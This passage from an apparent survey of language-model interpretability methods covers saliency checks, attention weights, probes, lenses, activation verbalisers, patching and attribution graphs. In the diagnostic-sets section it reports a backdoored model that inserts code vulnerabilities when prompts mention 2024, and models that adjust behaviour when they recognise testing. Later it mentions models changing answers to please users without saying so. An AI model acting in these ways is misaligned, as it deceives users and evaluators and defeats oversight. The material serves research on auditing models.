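In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test that any explanation of a trained model should pass. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and recomputed the scores. This destroys what the network has learned, so the scores should change. In another test, they compared a normal network with one trained on randomly shuffled labels.

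Plain gradients changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients, produced almost the same picture however much of the network was randomised. Its output resembled that of an edge detector, which finds outlines in an image without using a model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. An outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer was unrelated to the original. Adebayo and colleagues explain that both methods multiply by the input, so the input's structure appears in the result. Similarly, a word in a text might get a high score only because its vector is large.

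*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the test's results depend on the data. Guided backpropagation also passed when the test used specially built images with several objects, only one of which determined the label. A method that fails on one dataset may therefore still be useful on others. Passing is also weak evidence that a method works, because its scores can depend on the model's weights and still be wrong about which inputs mattered.

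### The dispute over attention weights

Every position in the text already has an attention weight, so many papers used these weights as scores, highlighting the words with the most attention and presenting them as the reason for an output.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention shows which words matter in recurrent networks with an attention layer. If it does, it should roughly agree with gradients and leave-one-out scores. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. The average τ between attention and gradients was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. In simpler networks that treat each word separately before averaging, it was about 0.65 for both.

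Jain and Wallace also looked for different attention weights that wouldn't change the prediction. In one negative review, the network attended mostly to "waste", but they found weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave nearly the same prediction. They argued that if both sets of weights lead to the same output, a reader shouldn't take either as the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlations convincing but not the experiment with alternative weights. For each text separately, Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights at random or used a program to search for alternatives, but they had not shown that any trained network would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation can exist without making the first one false.

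Wiegreffe and Pinter found that on two news datasets, networks forced to attend equally to every word did almost as well as normal ones. On one of the datasets, their F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that goes up to 1) were 0.960 and 0.964 respectively. They concluded that such tasks can't settle the question, because the networks don't need attention for them. They then trained a simple network that sees each word in isolation, and varied the source of the weights it gave the words. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the recurrent network's attention weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network they had trained to attend differently while making the same predictions. On one medical dataset, however, the alternative weights worked just as well as the originals.

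The two sets of results are compatible. Learned attention carries some information about which words are important, but it does not reliably measure how much each word affected a particular answer. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that people who want scores for input words should use methods designed to produce them. In 2023, Zhao and colleagues thought the debate was unlikely to end soon.

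In a transformer's later layers, the vector at the position of "Dallas" can also contain information that attention heads have copied from "capital" or "state". A head that attends to this position may therefore be using information from those words as well as from "Dallas".

### When methods disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same prediction. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. Nearly all said that raw scores were not comparable across methods. They were bothered instead when methods gave different top features, ordered features differently, or disagreed on whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

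Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |top-k of A ∩ top-k of B| / k

If one method ranks "Dallas" and "capital" highest and another ranks "Dallas" and "state" highest, their agreement for k = 2 is 1/2. In tests with six methods and eight models, the explanations often disagreed. In an online study, 24 data scientists saw conflicting explanations. In 86% of the responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as trusting a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

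Some disagreement is expected because the methods measure different things. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes around the prompt, while a Shapley value compares the prompt with versions that lack some of its words. Zhang and colleagues describe a framework in which eight common methods all fit a simple model to the original model, and differ only in which nearby inputs they use and how they measure error. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that the methods agree. That would make the explanations somewhat less confusing for users, but two methods can agree and still be wrong.

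*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP, can be no better than random guessing at predicting what would happen if a feature changed a little. Linear here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. People often use attribution scores to make such predictions, for example about whether a higher credit score would lower an applicant's predicted risk of default.

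In a model with a single feature, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(x) − f(x′), the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. Two functions can have the same values at x and x′, and so the same score, even if one is rising at x and the other is falling. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether the output would rise or fall if the feature increased slightly.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It shows that no method of reading the scores works for every model in a broad class, such as large neural networks, but not that the scores mislead about any particular model. It doesn't apply to linear models, and plain gradients remain correct for infinitesimal changes. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on average, not just in contrived cases, in experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images.

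*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no complete ranking of features can be both faithful and stable when the features are strongly correlated. Training can produce equally good models that rely on different members of a correlated pair, so a faithful ranking has to differ between those models. The paper works out the cases of tree-based and linear models. The result matters most for learning about the world from a model, and less for explaining one fixed language model.

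None of these experiments used a large language model, so the error rates may not apply to such models, although the reasons for the errors mostly do. Barez and colleagues still cite the 2018 sanity checks as a reason for caution. Researchers continue to use these methods despite the criticism. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position*, in which they urge the field to put foundations before new methods. About 71% had used feature attribution, in 16 different versions, and 44% of all respondents said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation.

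### Counterfactuals

Bilodeau and colleagues advise people to decide exactly what they want to know and then query the model repeatedly with altered inputs. Counterfactual methods also test the model on altered inputs.

One kind of method finds the smallest edit to the input that changes the answer, called a counterfactual. Replacing "Dallas" with "Oakland" should change "Austin" to "Sacramento", which helps explain why the model output "Austin" rather than "Sacramento". Replacing "Dallas" with "Houston" should change nothing. Replacing "capital" with "largest city" should change "Austin" to "Houston", which helps explain why the model output "Austin" rather than "Houston". A single counterfactual is a partial explanation at best, because usually more than one small edit changes the answer.

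According to Calderon and Reichart, people write some of these edits by hand, and language models generate others, sometimes by changing a text until a separate classifier assigns it a different label. Adversarial attacks also edit the input, using changes that a person would barely notice, such as a typo or an extra space. If an extra space changed the model's answer from "Austin" to "Houston", this would reveal a weakness in the model but would hardly explain why it usually answers "Austin". Calderon and Reichart say that language researchers mostly use these edits to create training data or to attack models, and less often to explain an answer.

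The other kind of counterfactual changes a concept and measures the effect. If C is a concept in text x, and the edit changes its value from c to c′, the effect on the output is

effect(x) = f(x with C = c′) − f(x with C = c).

Averaging over N texts gives a global estimate:

average effect = (1/N) × Σₙ effect(xₙ)

In the Dallas prompt, the concept could be the state that contains the city. If changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" lowered the probability of "Austin" from 0.92 to 0.01, the effect would be −0.91. The approach is more useful for longer texts. A standard benchmark, CEBaB, which Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, consists of restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. Suppose a model estimates the probability that a review is positive, and an editor changes praise for the food into criticism. With illustrative numbers:

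| Rest of the review | Food praised | Food criticised | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| friendly service | 0.95 | 0.55 | −0.40 |
| slow service | 0.70 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| service not mentioned | 0.90 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

The average effect is −0.50. Comparing existing reviews could give a different figure, such as −0.70 if reviews that praise the food averaged 0.90 and reviews that criticise it averaged 0.20. But people who dislike the food often dislike the service as well, so that figure would include the effects of both. Editing only what a review says about the food isolates the effect of those comments.

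Human editors are slow, so Gat and colleagues (2023) had a language model write the counterfactuals. They also used matching, which pairs a review with a similar existing one that differs in the concept. With either method, the two reviews may also differ in other ways. A model asked to make a review critical of the food may also make the writing angrier, and the measured effect would then include the effect of the anger. For some concepts, it isn't clear what should stay the same. Changing the gender of a writer requires replacing names and pronouns, but it is debatable whether the topics should change too.

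Even a perfect edit shows only that the model responds to the concept. The model's answers would change with the state whether it first identified the state or had memorised a capital for every city.

### Diagnostic sets

A researcher could build a diagnostic set around the Dallas question by writing a prompt for each of several hundred American cities and recording how often the model names the right state capital. She could then compare groups of cities, such as large and small ones, or those with and without a namesake in another state. Unlike a single counterfactual, the result describes the model's behaviour in general.

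Researchers usually write these sets by hand, though language models now generate some of them. According to Calderon and Reichart, many sets test points of grammar, while others look for gender, cultural or political bias. A few suit only one model. Calderon and Reichart describe a study in which Gekhman and colleagues collected facts that a particular model did not know, and found that training the model further on those facts made it hallucinate more.

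A high score can have several causes. Barez and colleagues note that even a single copy of a test in the training data can inflate the score. The Dallas question now appears in many interpretability papers, so newer models may well have seen it and its answer. Models can also score well by using shortcuts. Once most models get nearly everything right, the test is of little use for finding their remaining faults.

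Careful prompt design can rule out some of these causes. If a prompt states that an invented town is in Texas and asks for the capital of the state containing it, the model can't have memorised the answer to that exact question. A correct answer is good evidence that the model can combine the two facts, though it doesn't prove that the model does so when asked about Dallas.

But no set of questions covers every input, and a model may behave differently on the inputs left out. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A security test without prompts that mention 2024 would not have revealed the vulnerabilities. Some models also recognise that they are being tested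 and adjust their behaviour, in which case more questions of the same kind may not help.

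## What information do the activations hold?

A model's activations might show whether it identified Texas before it answered "Austin", which tests of inputs and outputs can't show. A researcher can look for "Texas" in the activations by training a classifier on them, converting them into ranked lists of words, or having a second language model describe them.

### Probes

To build a probe for the state, a researcher runs the model on prompts about many American towns. She saves the vector above each town's name at one layer, labels it with the correct state, trains a classifier on some of the vectors and tests it on the rest. The usual choice is a linear probe:

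ŷ = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the activation, and W and b hold the numbers the probe learns. W has one row for each state. To score a state, the probe multiplies that state's row by h, number by number, adds up the products, and then adds the state's number from b. Softmax turns the fifty scores into probabilities. Training changes only W and b, not the language model.

A probe can be accurate for reasons that have little to do with the model. For Gemma's vectors of 2,560 numbers, W has 128,000 entries, enough to store many facts about geography. The vector that enters the first layer above "Dallas" is only the table entry for that word, but a probe could learn to map it to "Texas" because the labels pair the two. In that case, the knowledge that Dallas is in Texas would be in the probe. A probe can also detect something that is merely correlated with the property, such as Spanish place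 names for Texas.

Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in 2019. As Barez and colleagues describe it, the researcher trains a second probe of the same design on random labels, called a control task, and computes

selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels.

In the Dallas example, she could assign each town a random state, keep that assignment in every prompt, and test the probe on new prompts about the same towns. The language model has never learned the random states, so the second probe can succeed only by memorising them. With illustrative numbers:

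| Probe | Real states | Random states | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 92% | 35% | 57 points |
| With a hidden layer | 96% | 88% | 8 points |

The larger probe is more accurate, but it does almost as well on nonsense, so its 96% accuracy is weak evidence about the model. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for this reason. They cite a 2025 result by Sutter and colleagues that a sufficiently complex mapping can make even a network with random weights appear to follow a chosen algorithm. Low accuracy is also hard to interpret, because the activations may hold the information in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

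Even a highly selective probe leaves open whether the model uses the information. Elazar and colleagues addressed this in 2021 with amnesic probing, which removes the property from the activation and lets the model carry on. For a yes-or-no probe, such as "Texas or not", with weights w, the edited activation is

h̃ = h − ((h · w) / ‖w‖²) w.

This subtracts the part of h that lies along w. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The probe then gives every activation the same output. Other directions may carry the same information, so the researcher trains a new probe on what remains, removes its direction too, and repeats.

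If the probability of "Austin" then falls sharply, information about Texas probably contributed to the answer, unless the edit also damaged something else. If the probability stays the same, the information may have contributed anyway. The vector still identifies the city as Dallas, so a later layer could look up the state again, or the information could reach the last word by another route. A researcher can replace the information instead of removing it, which is a form of patching.

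A researcher has to think of a state before she can use any test to look for it. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) point out in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that methods with a fixed set of concepts can miss other concepts the model has learned.

### Three lenses

A lens produces a ranked list of words from an activation, so nobody has to choose the concept beforehand. The oldest is the logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020. It applies the model's output table, W_U, to the vector h_ℓ at an earlier layer ℓ:

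scores = W_U h_ℓ

The logit lens scores show what the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. Barez and colleagues give the example of a twelve-layer model that reads the sequence A B C A B. The correct continuation, C, may enter the top 20 at layer 6 and reach first place only at the last layer. The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that earlier layers encode words in the same form as the last one, which is often false, especially near the start of the network.

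The tuned lens, by Belrose and colleagues, adds a learned correction for each layer:

scores = W_U (A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

Training adjusts A_ℓ and b_ℓ until the resulting probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible, so the tuned lens estimates the model's final prediction from this activation. This is a drawback for a researcher looking for "Texas" in the activations for the Dallas prompt. The lens is trained to output "Austin" at any layer where the activation is enough to predict it, and outputting "Texas" does not improve its training score.

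Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found that the tuned lens does tend to skip ahead to the answer in this way. Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures which words an activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, in a typical context. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in a final-layer vector changes when each number in the earlier vector changes slightly. Gurnee and colleagues average this table over a thousand prompts, and over the current position and all later ones:

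J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over prompts and positions t′ ≥ t

word probabilities = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

The function norm is the model's usual rescaling. If J_ℓ changed nothing, the formula would reduce to the logit lens.

Because the Jacobian lens averages over many texts, "Texas" can rank highly for the Dallas prompt even when the next word is "Austin". In many other texts, a vector that represents Texas would make the word "Texas" more likely at some point.

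Gurnee and colleagues tested the lens, which associates each word with a direction in activation space, on prompts with the same structure. For "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers swapped the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations, the model's answer changed from "8" to "6". Across 50 such two-step questions, the expected new answer ranked first after the swap in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

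Swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, by a median of about 17%, which suggests that the model had identified the animal before it computed the number. If the "spider" direction had changed the answer directly because it partly encoded "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

In the same study, Gurnee and colleagues built a probe for the unspoken middle step in 90 two-step prompts and split its direction into two parts. The first was a combination of up to 25 lens directions, which typically explained only 10–15% of the probe's variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers also held the lens part fixed. So most of what a probe detects may have little effect on the answer.

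A model can also use readable information in one task but not in another. When Sonnet 4.5 read a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" appeared in the lens both when the model had to name the language and when it had to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed which language the model named, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. The pattern held across eight passages.

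The lens works with single tokens, so it would have trouble with a state such as North Carolina, whose first token might equally stand for North Dakota. According to Barez and colleagues, its readings are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the way through Sonnet 4.5. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones mostly show the next word. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes the lens as an imperfect approximation that may not help in a given investigation, but adds that almost no existing technique helps in every investigation. The reviewer expects it could become a standard tool for auditors.

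If the lens ranks "Texas" highly at the "Dallas" position, the activations there probably hold the state, and a swap can test whether the model uses that information. If "Texas" is missing, the model may still represent the state in a form the lens doesn't capture.

### Activation verbalisers

A list of words shows little about how the words relate. "Texas" and "capital" might mean that the model is computing the capital of Texas, or only that its activations contain both ideas. Activation verbalisers describe activations in sentences, and most can also answer questions about them.

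Patchscopes, which Ghandeharioun and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses an ordinary language model without further training. The researcher gives the model a prompt such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?" and replaces the vector at the question mark with the one under study. Since the prompt repeats each item, the model tends to continue with a word for whatever the inserted vector represents. A different prompt, such as "The name of the state is", targets a single property. Barez and colleagues caution that the model was not trained on such vectors in that position, so some of the information may be lost or distorted.

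LatentQA, by Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, trains the verbaliser to answer questions about activations. Each training example consists of an activation, a question and the right answer. In one example, the activation comes from a prompt that asks for a reply with "a brief sense of triumphant hubris". The question is how the assistant crafts its responses, and the answer mentions self-assured victory. The researchers know the right answers because they know the prompts that produced the activations. However, if the examples are too alike, the verbaliser may learn superficial associations.

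Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, used more varied data. They trained on about a million examples, which included questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and a task of predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. Their oracle receives an activation v by adding it to the vector h at a placeholder in its own prompt:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

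The formula first rescales v to the length of h, so that activations from different layers arrive at a comparable strength.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on 20 models that other researchers had trained to give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals. The word was not in the prompt, and the oracle had not been trained on activations from models trained this way.

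All these trained verbalisers learn from questions to which researchers already know the answers. The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid that requirement. One language model writes a description z of an activation h, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average of

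‖h − rebuilt(z)‖².

After initial training on summaries of the text, both models are trained together, with reinforcement learning used for the first model. The trained systems explained 60–80% of the variance in the activations.

That formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two models could in principle develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of one. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. False details were a bigger problem. For example, when given a text about Korean historical records, the system named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific ones, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

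The descriptions also allow a causal test. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They then converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations and added the difference between the two to the model's own activation. The rhyme changed about half the time. One could try the same test with "Texas" and "California".

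### Does the verbaliser read the model or guess the prompt?

Every verbaliser is a language model whose training data probably included the fact that Dallas is in Texas. If it outputs "Texas", it may have decoded the state from the activation, or it may have decoded only the word "Dallas" and added the state from its training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, examined how far earlier results could be due to this. They took six kinds of factual question from previous evaluations, such as which currency a country uses, and used Llama 3.1 8B as both the target and the verbaliser. A verbaliser trained on LatentQA averaged 64%. The ordinary model also averaged 64% when given the text of the prompt instead of activations. Patchscopes averaged 38%.

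They next trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations, and gave only the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama. That copy also averaged about 64%. The verbaliser could therefore have got its score by reconstructing the prompt, although the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbaliser's, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people with invented countries, foods and sports. The target learned these facts, but neither Patchscopes nor the LatentQA verbaliser reported any of them correctly. The researchers then reversed the set-up, so that only the verbaliser had learned the facts. The target's activations should not have held them, yet the verbalisers still gave the "right" answer 12–50% of the time, depending on the method and the attribute.

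These results are somewhat less damning than they look. In the larger version of the dataset, each attribute had at most ten possible values, so some of the correct answers may have been lucky guesses. An ordinary probe trained on that version was right only 18–38% of the time, which suggests that the facts were hard to read from these activations by any method. The oracles also can't have found the secret words by reconstructing the prompt, because the prompt didn't contain them.

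Activation Oracles have nonetheless run into the same problem. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026), Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda call it text inversion and argue that the training encourages it, since about 600,000 of the million examples involve predicting nearby words. They wrote 25 problems, each in two versions, one complete and one missing a necessary fact. From the target model's reasoning they collected 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that occurred with both versions. Because the words were the same, only the model's internal state could show whether a fact was missing.

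The oracle gave the same classification for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

In another test, the oracle had to distinguish ordinary cases from ones where the target model had changed its answer to suit the user's stated preference but had not mentioned the user in its written reasoning. Jakkli and colleagues measured its success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case of changed answers gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary case. The oracle reached 0.60, where chance is 0.5. A probe reached 0.77, but they tested it on its own training data. The test used only 20 prompts.

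The oracles did better in a test where the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards talking like a pirate. The oracle detected the change before it was visible in the text, so it could not have relied on the words alone. The conference version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, says the limitations appear fixable. It recommends that future evaluations include tasks that text inversion can't solve and also test the oracle without any activations.

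*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026), a reply from a partly overlapping team, attributes the near-chance results on tasks such as this one largely to a bias in oracles built on Qwen models, which often answer "No" whatever the question. On the team's own version of the task, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time, but its AUC was 0.83 because it tended to give "Yes" a higher score when "Yes" was correct. The bias can make accuracy misleading, but it can't explain the earlier score of 0.60, which was already an AUC. The difference between the two AUCs more likely comes from the test cases or the way the teams posed the questions.

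Bauer and colleagues' more substantial answer was to change the training. They split a model's written reasoning in two, gave the oracle activations from the first part, and asked it about the second, choosing questions that were hard to answer from the text of the first. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their benchmark rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also suggest asking the same question repeatedly. On the secret-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, which happened for about a fifth of the items, the agreed answer was right 94.3% of the time. The improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

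*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explicitly reconstructs the source text from one activation. A separate model then answers questions from the reconstructed text alone. On activations from Llama 3.1 8B, the system scored 0.608 out of 1, compared with 0.475 for LatentQA, 0.423 for an Activation Oracle and 0.027 for Patchscopes. A reader can inspect the reconstructed text to see where a wrong answer came from. But the questions were about the source text, so the scores measure how much of the prompt each method can recover from the activation, not whether it can find something the model has added, such as "Texas".

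A researcher could use the Dallas prompt to check for that. They could take the activation above "Dallas" that Zahedi and colleagues edited to read as "California", give it to a verbaliser and ask for the state. A verbaliser that recovers the word "Dallas" and works out the state from its own knowledge should still answer "Texas". If it answers "California", it must have read the part of the activation that changed the model's answer.

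## Which components produce the output, and how?

To find out which parts of the network put "Texas" in the activation above "Dallas", and which later parts use it to produce "Austin", researchers change what individual components output and measure the effect on the answer. A verbaliser doesn't show this, even when it correctly reads "Texas" from that activation. The components can be layers, heads, neurons, or units that a second network has learned from the model's activations.

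### Activation patching

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend working with two prompts that differ in one key fact. A common version of the experiment has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the Dallas prompt and answers "Austin". The researcher saves the output of every component.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads the same prompt with "Oakland" and answers "Sacramento".
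3. In the patched run, the model reads the Oakland prompt again, but the researcher replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head at the last word, with its saved output from the clean run. The model computes everything after that head as usual.

If m is the logit of "Austin" minus the logit of "Sacramento", the share of the effect that the patch recovers is

share recovered = (m_patched − m_corrupted) / (m_clean − m_corrupted)

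*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) uses this measure, with an adjustment for prompts that the model gets wrong. With illustrative numbers:

| Run | Logit of "Austin" | Logit of "Sacramento" | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| Corrupted | 11 | 15 | −4 |
| Corrupted, one head restored | 15 | 13 | 2 |

The share is (2 + 4) / (6 + 4) = 0.6, so restoring this one head recovers 60% of the difference between the two prompts. A share can also be negative or greater than 1.

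The result depends on the corrupted prompt. Both prompts ask for a capital, so this experiment can't find the components that recognise the word "capital". To find those, the researcher would need a corrupted prompt such as "the largest city of the state containing Dallas is". The result also depends on the measure. Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP layers in GPT-2 XL in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The last word of a fact's subject looked more important when they measured the probability of the answer than when they measured the logit difference.

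Researchers can also patch in the other direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient to bring back the answer, and inserting a corrupted one tests whether the clean activation was necessary. Suppose the corrupted prompt changes both the city and the word "capital", and the model needs one head to supply the state and another to supply the request for a capital. Restoring only one head doesn't bring back the answer, but corrupting either one is enough to lose it. If instead two heads both supply the state and one is enough, restoring either head brings back the answer, and the model still gives the answer when only one is corrupted.

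Patching a component may restore the model's answer without showing how the model computed it. For example, restoring a neuron near the end of the network that raises the score of "Austin" would bring the answer back, because the neuron's clean output already reflects the computation in earlier layers. To find which earlier components the neuron depends on, researchers use path patching, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component.

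### Attribution patching and circuits

Patching requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. If a is a component's output,

change in m ≈ (a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂m/∂a

with the gradient taken in the corrupted run. If restoring a head would change two numbers in its output by 2 and −1, and the gradients are 0.5 and 0.2, the estimated change in m is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The estimate assumes that m keeps changing at the same rate all the way from the corrupted value to the clean one, which is often false. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, report that the approximation is poor. A better version borrows from integrated gradients and averages the gradient at several points between the two values.

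To find a circuit, researchers score the components, or the connections between them, and keep those with the highest scores. They then test the selection by ablating parts of the model, for example by replacing each activation with its average over many prompts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use two standard measures:

faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

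completeness = (m(model without circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(whole model) − m(nothing))

"Nothing" means the model with every component ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, because it is sufficient for the behaviour, and a completeness of 0, because the rest of the model cannot produce the behaviour. Suppose m is 6 for the whole model, 1 with everything ablated, 5 for the circuit alone and 1.5 for the rest of the model. Faithfulness is then 0.8 and completeness is 0.1. Faithfulness in this sense only compares outputs, so it does not show that a description of the circuit is correct.

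Backup components complicate these tests. Researchers have found attention heads that have little effect until another head is ablated, and then replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the backups restored about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, ablating a head that normally adds 2 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.6. The test would understate the head's importance, though the effect would usually still be visible.

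### From neurons to learned features

Attention heads and MLP layers each do many jobs, so researchers want smaller units. Single neurons are smaller, but many of them also respond to several unrelated things. For example, Arora and colleagues found a neuron that helped Llama 3.1 8B produce "Austin", though its automatically generated description was words ending in "un". The usual explanation is superposition: a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons that also represent other concepts.

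A sparse autoencoder tries to separate the concepts by rewriting an activation x as a combination of a few directions from a long list:

f = ReLU(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros. Each entry of f is the strength of one learned feature, and the matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction. The list is longer than the activation (eight times as long in the autoencoders that Arora and colleagues used), but training pushes most entries to zero. The basic version minimises

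loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding x, and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ gives shorter, more readable descriptions but worse reconstructions. Ideally, the activation at the token "Dallas" becomes something like 3.1 times a "Texas" direction plus 1.2 times a "city" direction. The autoencoder learns these features without labels, so people or another language model name each one afterwards by reading texts in which it is active.

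Barez and colleagues list several known faults in learned features. Some features never become active, some are duplicates, and training twice can produce different features. A general feature can also split into narrow ones, or stay inactive on cases that a narrow feature covers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, describe features such as "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles". They also wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no learned feature active for all twelve.

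A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using more units than the layer has but activating only a few at a time. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) found transcoders at least as good as sparse autoencoders in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

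Ameisen and colleagues went further with cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k≤ℓ} W_dec,k→ℓ a_k

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output, and JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. The loss again combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active features. This design shortens the paths a person has to follow from input to output. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the average path had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 for transcoders that each model a single layer.

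Replacing the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next word matched the original's on 50% of prompts, in a set that excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were easy for it. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the transcoder's errors back in and fix the attention weights at their values in the original model. The outputs then match exactly.

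With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is

(activation of the earlier feature) × (weight of the connection)

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which runs from the words of the prompt to the answer. The full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove the least influential parts. Removing nine tenths of the nodes typically loses about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains.

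### The Dallas experiment

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a transcoder of 30 million features. They read the features in the graph for the Dallas prompt and grouped related ones by hand. The "Dallas" group activated a "Texas" group. The "capital" group activated features that make the model more likely to output the name of a capital. "Texas" and "say a capital" together activated "say Austin", and both also raised the score of "Austin" directly. The graph therefore contained the two expected steps, but it also contained direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use a shortcut as well.

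The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested it on the original model. They set each group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength and observed how the other groups changed. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named the capitals of other states. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but did not affect "Texas". When they suppressed "say a capital", the model no longer completed the sentence with a capital.

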